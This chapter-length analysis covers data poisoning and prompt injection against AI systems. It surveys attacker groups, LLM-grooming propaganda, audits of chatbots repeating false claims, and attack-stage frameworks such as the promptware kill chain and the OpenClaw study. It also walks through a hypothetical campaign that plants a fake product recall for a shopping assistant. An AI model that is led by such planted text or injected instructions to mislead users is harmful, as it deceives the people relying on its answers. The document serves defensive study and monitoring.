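Manipulating an AI system takes so little skill and money that many kinds of people can try it. Hershkovitz sorts them into eight classes: states, proxies who work for states, insiders, corporate competitors, cybercriminals, supply-chain actors, hacktivists and low-resource actors such as hobbyists. These classes overlap because they mix criteria. "Hacktivist" describes a motive, "low-resource" describes means, and "supply-chain actor" describes a position. Even a website that unknowingly hosts a poisoned model can be a supply-chain actor. Attackers fall into five groups when sorted by what they want.

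| Attacker | Aim | Usual means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and their contractors | Spread a political message or weaken an opponent | Web pages in bulk, invented institutes, Wikipedia edits | The pro-Russian Pravda network |
| Criminals | Money | Corrupting systems that detect fraud or spam | Spammers who reported spam to Gmail as "not spam" |
| Companies | Sales | Pages written for AI search, planted reviews, prompts hidden in links | The 31 companies in Microsoft's report on "Summarize with AI" buttons |
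| Insiders | Revenge, or payment from someone else | Direct access to training data and labels | An annotator with a grievance who mislabels examples (hypothetical) |
| Activists | Protest, or protecting their own work | False posts, altered images | The Reddit forum r/PoisonAI |

The evidence for these groups is uneven. Hershkovitz writes that criminals already rent out poisoned datasets and models, but he cites academic experiments and online explainers, not a police or court case. He divides insiders into angry ones, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, and those recruited by a state, a rival or a gang, who plant something subtle and lasting. A recruited insider belongs in two rows of the table. States also hire criminals and private firms so they can deny involvement.

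### Companies and activists

Hershkovitz's corporate class consists of firms that sabotage a rival, as Marlow's competitor does. The companies in Microsoft's report were instead promoting themselves, and an industry now helps others do the same. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), and cites a projection that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. The Cipher Brief reports that online shops in China openly sell GEO tools for about $520 to $4,765 per three months. One provider, which claims more than 200 clients, guarantees a place in the top three on any AI platform.

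Much of this work is harmless, such as rewriting a product page so that a chatbot can find the price. But Google's spam rules now forbid attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in Search, and a spam update in June 2026 began enforcing them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. The rules cover only Google's own search, and violations are hard to recognise when a planted recommendation reads like a real one.

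Activists want the damage to be noticed. An anonymous Reddit user founded r/PoisonAI in January 2026 and told the magazine Exame that hatred of generative AI was the only reason. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) put the forum's membership at 34,000 in mid-August, while AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the forum r/poison, gave 46,000 a few days later. In June its members got the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from his vice-president. DuckDuckGo's AI summary drew on Reddit posts and a fake local news site. The model may have summarised these false sources correctly. The security specialist Teddy Ferdinand points out that the error was not a hallucination, in which a model makes up something its sources don't contain.

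Nightshade, a tool for artists, works on training data instead. It changes images in ways that people barely notice, so that a model trained on many of them learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of picture. Artists can argue that this harms only developers who took their images without permission. Hershkovitz describes Nightshade as both a protest tactic and a way to protect intellectual property.

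### When a government pays for the content

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Israel had funded a fake think tank to influence chatbots. US government records confirm the funding, but not that chatbots were the target. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do publicity work for a foreign government in the United States to register with the Justice Department and file copies of what they distribute. On 7 August the department received copies of pages from the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", including its *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026).

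According to Diario TI's *Un sitio financiado por Israel buscó influir en las respuestas*, the registration file shows that the communications firm Piro works for Havas Media Germany, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Two work orders allot $100,000 to editorial research and $900,000 to a digital communication project. The contracts don't name the Hanover Institute, so its share of the money is unknown. The institute's website does name all three organisations, and states that the funder doesn't choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions.

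Siasat's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* notes that Piro does not say in its filing that the work is meant to influence AI models. The evidence for that aim is circumstantial but fairly strong. Gokmen (2026), in *Israel creates fake think tank in apparent bid to influence AI chatbots*, reports that Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization" and describes the service's content as "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Most of the institute's titles are questions that a user might type into a chatbot. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, summarises the Guardian's investigation, which found that the site also had an llms.txt file at first.

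The speed of publication is less clear than that headline suggests. The filed copies are dated June and July, with a note that they were updated on 6 August, the day the nine-day count begins. Either the institute wrote some of the reports earlier or it backdated them.

ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute when the news site Politico asked them neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. This shows that chatbots can cite the pages, but not how often they do or whether the pages change the answers.

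Piro's co-founder told Politico that the firm was hired to publish accurate, sourced information and counter misinformation about Israel. Some of the pages fit that description. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refuted an antisemitic conspiracy theory in all 20 of its answers, while Reddit posts supporting the theory outnumbered those opposing it by about seven to one. Other pages cover disputed facts of the war, often relying on the Israeli military and Foreign Ministry.

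A separate Israeli contract explicitly covers chatbots. It is with Clock Tower X, the firm of political strategist Brad Parscale, and calls for "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using front websites to influence search results and chatbots. He objected to any suggestion of secrecy because his public filings list the sites.

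The International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel, had no such disclosure. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting the institute. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reviewed 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were real academic work under the wrong authors' names.

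Disclosure distinguishes the Hanover case from the Burke case for anyone who visits the websites. It may not help a chatbot's user, because the model can quote a Hanover report as a think tank's work and omit the funding notice. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine also runs AI-enabled operations to counter Russia's. Defining poisoning by method would cover all these governments and many advertisers. If the definition depends on hostility instead, someone has to decide whose message is legitimate. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and Defence Ministry supported Hershkovitz's own research, and the state operations he uses to illustrate his actor classes are Russian and Chinese.

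### LLM grooming and the Pravda network

Researchers have studied Russian propaganda in chatbots more than any other country's. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for mass-publishing a narrative online so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. Its example was the Pravda network, whose websites publish more than three million pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages.

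The group inferred the aim from the websites' design. The pages were so unpleasant for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be automated distribution, according to American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* That is plausible, but mass-produced propaganda might look much the same if its makers wanted higher search rankings or a large number of articles to show their employer.

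The network has also reached Wikipedia. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to it across 44 language editions, with 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian. The other 42 editions averaged roughly ten each. The links show that the material is where developers collect text, but not that any model learned from it, so they don't establish his conclusion that the operation successfully poisons training data.

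### Five audits, five results

Most of the evidence on what this propaganda has achieved comes from audits, in which researchers question chatbots and count the bad answers. The results range from 5% to 71%. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post harshly criticizing one of these audits, cites two others. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues published a test of that finding in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025. In their test, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network.

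The British think tank Demos published its audit, *GEO for Geopolitics*, in July 2026. Its researchers, led by Miller, took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The founder of the Wagner mercenary force set up this organisation, which presents itself as a human rights group and has been sanctioned by the EU and the US. The researchers asked five models in English, German and French about the claims, one of which was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6% served the propaganda's purpose and 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that another 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

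The highest figures come from Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an October audit of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The organisation looked for data voids, topics with so little reliable material that whatever has been published dominates search results. One was Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which Russian state media reported and mainstream media did not. Claude repeated such claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

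| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim and, according to critics, some cautious answers | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims from the same network | Repeating disinformation | 5% |
| Same | Same | Citing the network, with or without a warning | 8% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The war in Ukraine | "Russian-influenced" answers, in American Sunlight's words | About 18% |
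| Demos | 50 claims by one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |

### Why the figures differ

Chatbots tend to go along with what a question assumes, so the wording of the questions affects the results. "Why did Marlow recall its kettles?" is more likely to get the false answer than "Are Marlow kettles safe?" According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood. NewsGuard also declined to release the full list, so nobody else can measure how much the wording contributed. A test made up largely of leading questions doesn't measure what the average user sees, although people do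 ask such questions, particularly when they have already heard a rumour.

How answers are scored can change the result just as much. An answer such as "Russia claims to have taken Volnoye, but I found no independent confirmation" repeats the claim, but it also tells the reader what a careful journalist would. The Global Disinformation Index published enough detail to recalculate its figures under other scoring rules.

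| Answers counted as failures | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| All that repeat the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Those that repeat it without flagging or contradicting it | 28% | 57% |
| Those that present it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models look equally bad under the first rule, but Mistral does twice as badly as Claude under the second. These figures are rough. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral confirmed the capture in one answer and said in another that there was no evidence for it. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions. The Demos result also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter scorer who also counted answers that failed to mention the sanctions would report 47.5% instead of 16.6%.

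Data voids explain much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues found that citations of the Pravda network appeared almost entirely when a question matched a story that only the network had published, and that the answers usually carried a warning. They concluded that the cause was a lack of better sources. The Global Disinformation Index chose its questions from such gaps on purpose, so its figures say little about ordinary use. The overall failure rate $r$ is an average of two rates:

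$$r = v \, r_{\text{void}} + (1 - v)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $v$ is the share of users' questions that fall into a data void, $r_{\text{void}}$ is the failure rate for those questions, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the rate for all others. Suppose one question in a hundred falls into a void and a model presents the claim as true 34% of the time, as Mistral did. The voids would then add 0.34 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or about one answer in 300. Nobody has published a good estimate of $v$.

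Some researchers present data voids as an alternative explanation to LLM grooming, but an attacker can create a void by inventing an event. Reputable outlets had nothing to write about Volnoye before the claim appeared, and an invented kettle recall would leave the same gap. The void explanation does suggest that the audience is limited. If false claims surface mainly when someone asks about them specifically, most people who see them will already have come across the story elsewhere.

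The models tested also differ. Miller describes the Demos models as "frontier" models, but some of those named in Nilsson-Julien's article don't appear to be. GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 are small models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was older than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already ran Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral pointed out that the researchers had tested a raw model, without the extra checks in its finished product. Both companies have reputations to protect, but their point is fair. The Demos audit shows that such models can repeat propaganda, but its 16.6% figure may not apply to the chatbots most people used in July 2026.

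Newer models are still vulnerable, as the results for Claude Sonnet 5 show. How a company sets up search also matters. During the October audit, Claude read pages from the Russian state outlets TASS, RT and Sputnik. The auditors never saw Mistral do so, yet Mistral presented more claims as true. *Invisible Source Skew* (DiResta, 2026) argues that such decisions by AI companies, which users can't see, also reshape the flow of information.

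flyingpenguin offers one further objection that carries little weight. NewsGuard also got 16.6% in a May 2025 test about Australian elections, and the blog takes this match with Demos as a sign of a flaw in the test design. Two audits with different topics and scoring can produce the same number by chance. The blog is on firmer ground when it warns that inflated figures help the propagandists. Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, has cited Western research as proof that her network is effective.

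### Half a million answers a month

The audits measure how often a chatbot fails when researchers question it. In 2026 the American Sunlight Project tried to estimate how many such answers people actually receive. For each EU country, it multiplied five numbers:

$$N = P \times u \times g \times m \times q$$

Here $P$ is the population, and $u$ is the share of people who use chatbots for news, from the Reuters *Digital News Report* of 2025. The group used Google search data to find $g$, the share of interest in news that concerns Ukraine. $m$ is the average number of prompts per chatbot visit, and $q$ is the share of answers under Russian influence, for which the group used the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure of 18%. The EU total was 504,060 such answers a month, including 126,710 in Germany.

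The group calls this a conservative baseline. It assumed each person who gets news from a chatbot does so only once a month, which is surely too low. It also missed searches about the war that mention neither Ukraine nor Russia, and it assumed people ask no more questions about news than about other subjects.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. The 18% comes from questions that researchers wrote, and ordinary users may ask different ones. American Sunlight first describes the figure as a share of responses and later as Russia's share of the sources that chatbots cite, which is a different quantity. An answer can also cite a Russian outlet to report what Moscow claims, which doesn't mislead anyone. Google searches may be a poor guide to what people ask chatbots.

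Since the total is a product, an error in any factor changes it by the same proportion. At the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, the same calculation gives about 140,000 answers a month. With three news visits per person instead of one, that becomes 420,000. The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, but it doesn't support the claim that users see "at least" 500,000. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believed what they read.

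### What website settings reveal about intent

Demos also argued that the people behind the Foundation to Battle Injustice built its websites for AI systems to read. According to Miller, 98% of the pages his team audited allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. The blog flyingpenguin identifies the setting as max-snippet:-1, a line in a page's code that lets search engines show an extract of any length. It objects that a standard plugin for WordPress, the widely used website software, adds this line automatically. The blog found the same line on Demos's page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it. Search Engine Journal's article on Google's spam rules also has it.

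A comparison of probabilities shows why this matters. In Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{setting} \mid \text{built for AI})}{P(\text{setting} \mid \text{not built for AI})}$$

Demos's 98% helps estimate the ratio's numerator, but estimating the denominator requires a sample of ordinary websites. If 70% of those had the setting, the ratio would be 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, and finding the setting would be only weak evidence of propaganda. If only 1% had it, the ratio would be 98. Three pages that have the setting but no propaganda purpose can't establish the percentage, but they make 1% hard to believe.

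Demos found other features that are better evidence of deception. The pages contained made-up chains of attribution, and 437 different links led to the same organisation's material across several sites, so one source looked like many. But these methods also work on human readers and ordinary search engines. Hershkovitz notes that propagandists and spammers used link farms (groups of sites that link to each other to raise their search rankings) long before language models existed. The pages might therefore reach chatbots as a side effect of an older technique.

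To show that the makers had AI systems in mind, researchers could compare the sites with others that run the same software, or check whether the pages changed once chatbots began to search the web. Internal documents would be more direct evidence, like the Clock Tower X contract for one of Israel's contractors. Demos has only the design of the pages as evidence. Miller says that GEO companies aren't waging information warfare for states, but are developing skills that states could easily use.

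### Training, retrieval or the question itself

A model that repeats a false claim might have learned it in training, found it in a search or picked it up from the user's question, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Demos attributes its results to retrieval, but flyingpenguin objects that the test couldn't rule out training. An answer that links to a propaganda page probably drew on it, but a model can also use pages without citing them. In the October audit, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations, so the auditors had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

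Timing sometimes rules out training data as the source of a false claim. The false story that Trump had died of rabies was new when DuckDuckGo repeated it, and the summary relied on the planted posts, so retrieval is the obvious explanation. Older claims have had years to enter training data, so it takes an experiment to tell whether a model learned them in training or retrieved them.

The Global Disinformation Index ran part of one, blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results and comparing 34 pairs of answers. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13. The sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect, but the result raises the possibility that the claims also came from unlisted sites, from training or from the wording of the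 questions.

A fuller experiment would put the same kinds of questions to one model under four conditions. The results in this table are invented.

| Condition | Where a false claim could come from | Answers that repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Search on | Hostile sites, other sites, training, the question | 17% |
| Search on, hostile sites blocked | Other sites, training, the question | 12% |
| Search off | Training, the question | 10% |
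| Search off, with claims the researchers have just made up | The question | 8% |

Subtracting each row from the one above it separates the causes. In this example, the hostile sites account for 5 percentage points, other websites for 2 and training for 2. The remaining 8 come from the model's tendency to agree with the question. An audit with only the first condition would make all 17 points look like the effect of propaganda, although nearly half come from this tendency. The last comparison is valid only if the invented claims are about as believable as the real ones. Search can also turn up corrections, which would make some of the differences negative.

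To detect a drop from 17% to 12% reliably, the experiment would need about 800 independent answers in each condition, and repeated answers to the same question don't count as independent. Demos collected 3,000 responses from five models, or about 600 per model if it divided them evenly.

Even if a model clearly learned a claim in training, it could have learned it from news articles that reported or debunked the claim, not from the Pravda network. To isolate the network's contribution, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with the network's pages and one without, and ask both the same questions with search turned off. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude, but they could do it on a small scale with an openly documented model such as Olmo 3.

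## How an attack is divided into stages

The word "stage" has two senses in the literature on these attacks. A pipeline stage is the point at which bad data enters the victim system, such as pre-training or retrieval. A campaign stage is a step in the attacker's own operation, such as planting text or checking whether it worked. A defender can use the pipeline stage to decide which part of the system to inspect, and the campaign stage to judge how far the attacker has got.

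A campaign can affect several pipeline stages and be at a different campaign stage in each. For example, Marlow's competitor might spread his false story about a recall on forums and also rate a chatbot's answers.

| Pipeline stage | February | June | The following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Planting: he posts the story on forums | Waiting: a crawler has saved the posts, but no developer has trained on them | Active: a new model repeats the story without searching |
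| Retrieval | Planting: the same posts | Active: a search assistant quotes the posts | Renewing: moderators have deleted the posts, so he writes new ones |
| Feedback | Not started | Planting: his accounts click thumbs-down on answers that recommend Marlow | Waiting: the developer has not yet trained on those ratings |

In June the search assistant is already misleading shoppers, while the attack on pre-training has had no effect yet. If moderators delete the posts that month, the assistant may stop quoting them, but the crawler's copies can still reach a training set.

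### The kill chain and its promise

Most models of campaign stages descend from the Cyber Kill Chain, which the US defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. According to Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, the company borrowed the idea from the military, where a kill chain is a series of steps an attack must complete.

Infosec Institute's *How to Use the MITRE ATT&CK® Framework and the Lockheed Martin Cyber Kill Chain Together* lists the kill chain's seven steps. In an ordinary break-in, an attacker studies a company (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization) and emails it to an employee (delivery). The file exploits a flaw in the employee's software (exploitation) and installs itself (installation). It then connects to the attacker to receive commands (command and control), and the attacker steals documents (actions on objectives).

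If the attacker needs every step, a defender who breaks any one of them stops the attack. Let $d_i$ be the chance that the defender stops step $i$ when the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = (1 - d_1)(1 - d_2) \cdots (1 - d_7)$$

If a defender has an independent 20% chance of stopping each of the seven steps, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Defences that each fail four times out of five therefore stop 79% of attacks when combined, which is why security teams like the model. But the benefit depends on the number of steps. An attack that needs only two would succeed 64% of the time against the same defences. The defender also has to be able to interrupt each step.

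### Sixteen tactics in no fixed order

MITRE, the US non-profit research organisation behind ATLAS, also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how ordinary intruders behave. ATLAS and ATT&CK both group techniques under "tactics", which are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) numbers its sixteen tactics in this order: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, AI model access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Fourteen of these correspond to ATT&CK tactics, and ATLAS adds AI model access and AI attack staging.

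An attack need not follow the numbered order of the tactics. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK tactics as "unordered", because an attacker's goals change during an operation and some tactics may never occur. ATLAS's case records also depart from the numbered order. In one, a team trying to fool a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern reached discovery, the tenth tactic, before it collected the data it needed, which is resource development, the second. It later designed the pattern, which is the thirteenth tactic, and then returned to the second to print it.

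The record for Microsoft's chatbot Tay has four steps. Users interacted with the bot (AI model access), exploited the loop that fed conversations back into its training (initial access), skewed its data with abusive language (persistence) and got it to abuse other people unprompted (impact). The third step assumes that Tay was learning from its users, which remains unproven. If Tay was only repeating what they said, the attack had no persistence step and consisted of little more than access and impact.

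Persistence is also an odd tactic to list poisoning under. MITRE defines it as maintaining a foothold, with poisoned training data as one of the things an attacker leaves behind. That fits an intruder who is inside a company's network and corrupts its data to get back in later. Marlow's competitor has no foothold to maintain, because his whole attack is the poisoned text.

### Chains built for AI applications

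Two proposals from 2026 adapt the kill chain to applications that act on a language model's output. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "promptware" for prompts that work like malware, and divides an attack into seven stages.

| Stage | Meaning in the promptware chain |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context, the material it reads before it answers |
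| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse (jailbreaking) |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model report which files, tools and other agents it can reach |
| Persistence | The text survives in a document store or in the assistant's memory |
| Command and control | The compromised assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The text spreads to other agents, applications or users |
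| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted, such as stolen data or a payment |

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, went through five of these stages. It arrived by email, used role-play to get past the assistant's restrictions and stayed in the mail database. It then copied itself into outgoing messages and leaked data.

Brodt and colleagues rank memory as the stronger form of persistence because it doesn't depend on retrieval. The "Summarize with AI" attacks in Microsoft's report were designed to persist in memory. They used three of the seven stages: access through a link, persistence in memory and, if the attack worked, a biased recommendation. They needed no jailbreak because a request to remember a company looks harmless.

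Brodt and colleagues applied their chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and concluded that attacks have steadily grown longer. They give three different counts of cases with at least four stages: 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table of results by period. The count of 15 matches the number for 2025 and 2026 alone. In the table, the average case had 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 afterwards, so most of the rise came between 2023, which had only three cases, and 2024. No case had more than five stages, which Morris II had already reached in early 2024. The team also chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the figures are weak evidence of what criminals usually do.

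An earlier abstract of *The Promptware Kill Chain* listed five stages, leaving out reconnaissance and command and control. These two later additions are the rarest stages in the paper's 36 cases, with reconnaissance appearing in one and command and control in two. One of the two command and control cases, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, lasted only a single session, although the paper requires persistence for command and control and defines persistence as surviving across sessions.

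The second proposal comes from a study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Their attack chain has six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. They took five from ATT&CK and added context manipulation, in which the attacker corrupts what the model reads so that the model itself chooses a harmful action.

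The new stage exists because ordinary security controls check commands but not what prompted them. If a planted document causes the model to try to delete a folder, the control receives a normal request from a permitted tool and cannot detect the attacker's influence. ATT&CK has no tactic for this. ATLAS covers prompt injection but lists it under execution.

Suwansathit and colleagues combine the six stages with ten attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can interact with the agent, in a matrix of 60 cells, and mark 26 of them as exploitable. For example, the surface through which users install "skills" (add-on instructions for the agent) is marked at initial access, context manipulation and impact. One malicious skill followed that path. It posed as a tool for financial data, and its instructions required the user to first install another program, which was malware. The agent passed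 this instruction on to the user. Any user who followed it ran the malware directly, so the agent's controls on commands did not apply.

The matrix shows where an attack is possible, but not how common it is. Communication between agents has marks at all six stages but only one advisory. The agent's context window, the main surface for context manipulation, accounts for 11 of the 470 advisories, or 2.3%. That may understate the problem, because people file advisories about faults in code, and a false document misleading a model may not count as a code fault.

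The OpenClaw study also suggests a limit to the idea that blocking one step is enough to stop an attack. It describes how three flaws, none rated critical, can be combined to get from one tool call to running an attacker's code on the user's computer. Repairing any of the three would block that path. But OpenClaw handles trust separately in each component, so Suwansathit and colleagues argue that repairing one component at a time leaves other combinations open.

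Some terms also mean different things in different models. In ATLAS, reconnaissance means researching the target before gaining access. In the promptware chain, the planted prompt carries out reconnaissance after access. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking a model in the promptware chain, but gaining the power to run more commands in the OpenClaw chain. Brodt and colleagues classify a poisoned memory as persistence, while Suwansathit and colleagues classify it as context manipulation. Security teams that use different models could therefore disagree about an event's stage, or mean different events when they report the same stage.

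Even MITRE's own catalogues divide attacks differently. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that in April ATT&CK split its defense evasion tactic into two, stealth and defense impairment. The July edition of ATLAS still has a single defense evasion tactic.

### A model for influence operations

DISARM, an open framework for describing disinformation campaigns, divides them into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. A propagandist decides what to make people believe, creates accounts and content, publishes the content, and checks the effect. The framework divides each phase into tactics.

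These four phases describe the Pravda network or the Foundation to Battle Injustice better than a chain built around malware does, because their operators publish openly and don't need to break into anything. They also include a separate phase for measurement. However, they assume that published content reaches its audience directly. In LLM grooming, the content first passes through a crawler, a training run or a search index, none of which the propagandist controls.

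### One campaign from start to finish

None of these models covers a whole campaign to change what an AI system tells people. The competitor's campaign against Marlow has eight steps.

He first chooses a topic with little coverage. Many sites review Marlow's main kettle, so he picks a discontinued travel model that nobody writes about and invents a recall. A defender can't observe this decision, but Marlow could look for the same gap and publish a page on the travel kettle's safety record.

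Next, he learns what the system reads by asking a shopping assistant ordinary questions about travel kettles and noting which sites it cites. The assistant's operator logs these questions, but they look like any other shopper's.

To build sources, he sets up a consumer-advice website and opens accounts on a forum that the assistant often cites. The warning signs are a new domain and a group of accounts created at about the same time. The domain registrar and the forum can see these signs, but the AI company probably can't.

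Then he plants the recall story on the website and in the forum. The false claim is now public for the first time, so moderators could remove it and Marlow could find it by searching for its own name.

He now has to wait for ingestion. A search tool might index the page within days, but a new model might not appear for a year. An AI developer could use this time to check whether pages it has collected have disappeared or changed. This would catch the forum posts if moderators had deleted them, but not the competitor's own website, which would not have changed.

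An innocent shopper activates the attack by asking whether the travel kettle is safe, which prompts the assistant to report the recall. If the assistant searched for its answer, the operator can record which page it retrieved, but there is no such page if the model learned the story in training.

The competitor measures the result by asking the same question himself, perhaps every week. An operator might notice an account that keeps asking about one discontinued kettle and never buys anything, but this is weak evidence of an attack because a worried owner of the kettle might do the same.

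Finally, the attacker renews the campaign. When the forum deletes his posts, he publishes the story elsewhere, and when a new model comes out, he tests again. Repetition helps the defender, who has seen the story before and can search for other copies.

The following table matches each step to the nearest stage in each model, with a dash where the model has none.

| Step | Cyber Kill Chain | ATLAS | Promptware | OpenClaw | DISARM |
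|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a topic | – | – | – | – | Plan |
| Learn what the system reads | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | – | – | Plan |
| Build sources | Weaponization | Resource development | – | – | Prepare |
| Plant | Delivery | Initial access or persistence | Initial access | Initial access | Execute |
| Wait for ingestion | – | – | Initial access, continued | – | – |
| Activate | Exploitation | Impact | Actions on objective | Context manipulation | Execute |
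| Measure | – | AI attack staging, in part | – | – | Assess |
| Renew | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these matches are loose. ATLAS's AI attack staging includes checks on whether an attack works, but in its case records these are mostly rehearsals before the real attack, while the competitor measures afterwards and keeps measuring. The promptware chain has no separate stage for waiting, but its initial access begins when the attacker plants a prompt and ends only when the prompt reaches the model's context, so this stage could last for months if nobody asks about the page.

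A team could describe the whole campaign by using DISARM for the early steps and for measurement, and one of the AI chains for what happens inside the application. The team would still have to add its own terms for waiting and renewal.

### Where the chain idea fails

The kill chain describes a break-in, but poisoning may not involve one. A competitor is allowed to open a website and to post from a forum account, and can do both without getting past a password or putting malware on the AI company's network. These early steps take place on other people's systems, so the company can't interrupt them without help from a forum, a registrar or the operator of a crawler.

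Another problem is the delay between planting and effect. In a conventional intrusion, a security team that finds malware at the installation step may still have time to remove it before the attacker steals anything. But when a newly trained model repeats the recall story, the competitor may have finished a year earlier, and the original posts may be gone, along with any evidence of who wrote them. The delay also gives defenders more time to act before training begins, but only if someone is checking for planted posts.

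The attacker also doesn't need a channel for sending orders. A conventional intruder usually sends orders to the compromised machine, and defenders can detect or block that traffic. Once a false claim is in a training set or a search index, the attacker doesn't need to send anything more. The competitor can check whether the attack worked by asking a question, as any other customer would.

A campaign may also have several routes, and then breaking one link stops only one of them. Suppose the story can reach shoppers through training data, through search or through feedback, and that each route has just two steps that a defender could interrupt. With a 20% chance of stopping each step, each route succeeds 64% of the time. If the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

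$$1 - (1 - 0.64)^3 \approx 0.95$$

Real routes aren't fully independent, because a developer who learns of the recall story can search for it everywhere. But even a partly independent second or third route reduces the value of blocking the first.

The chain idea works better when the attacker wants an agent to do something, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, because the operator can still block the harmful command at the end, no matter how the attacker introduced the behaviour.

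Brodt and colleagues build their defence on these later steps. Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) summarises an article in which Bruce Schneier and his coauthors recommend assuming that the attacker's text will get in and limiting what it can do. For instance, an assistant could ask the user before it saves a memory, so a visitor who clicked a "Summarize with AI" button could refuse. The paper rates this as a moderate inconvenience and warns that people will approve some bad requests by mistake. Running an agent's actions in a sealed environment gives stronger protection but removes useful functions.

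### Using stages to place monitoring

Stages can still help defenders decide where to keep records, even when they can't stop an attack by blocking one stage. In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues divide the handling of a request into eight steps, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, and list what to log along the way. These steps happen in the victim's system, so they subdivide the pipeline stage but don't show how far the attacker has got.

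For retrieval, the paper recommends logging the identity and rank of each retrieved document, its source and age, and a hash of the passage the model read. If a shopper complains about the false recall, the operator can use the log to find the page behind the answer, check whether its text has changed since, and look up every other answer that used it.

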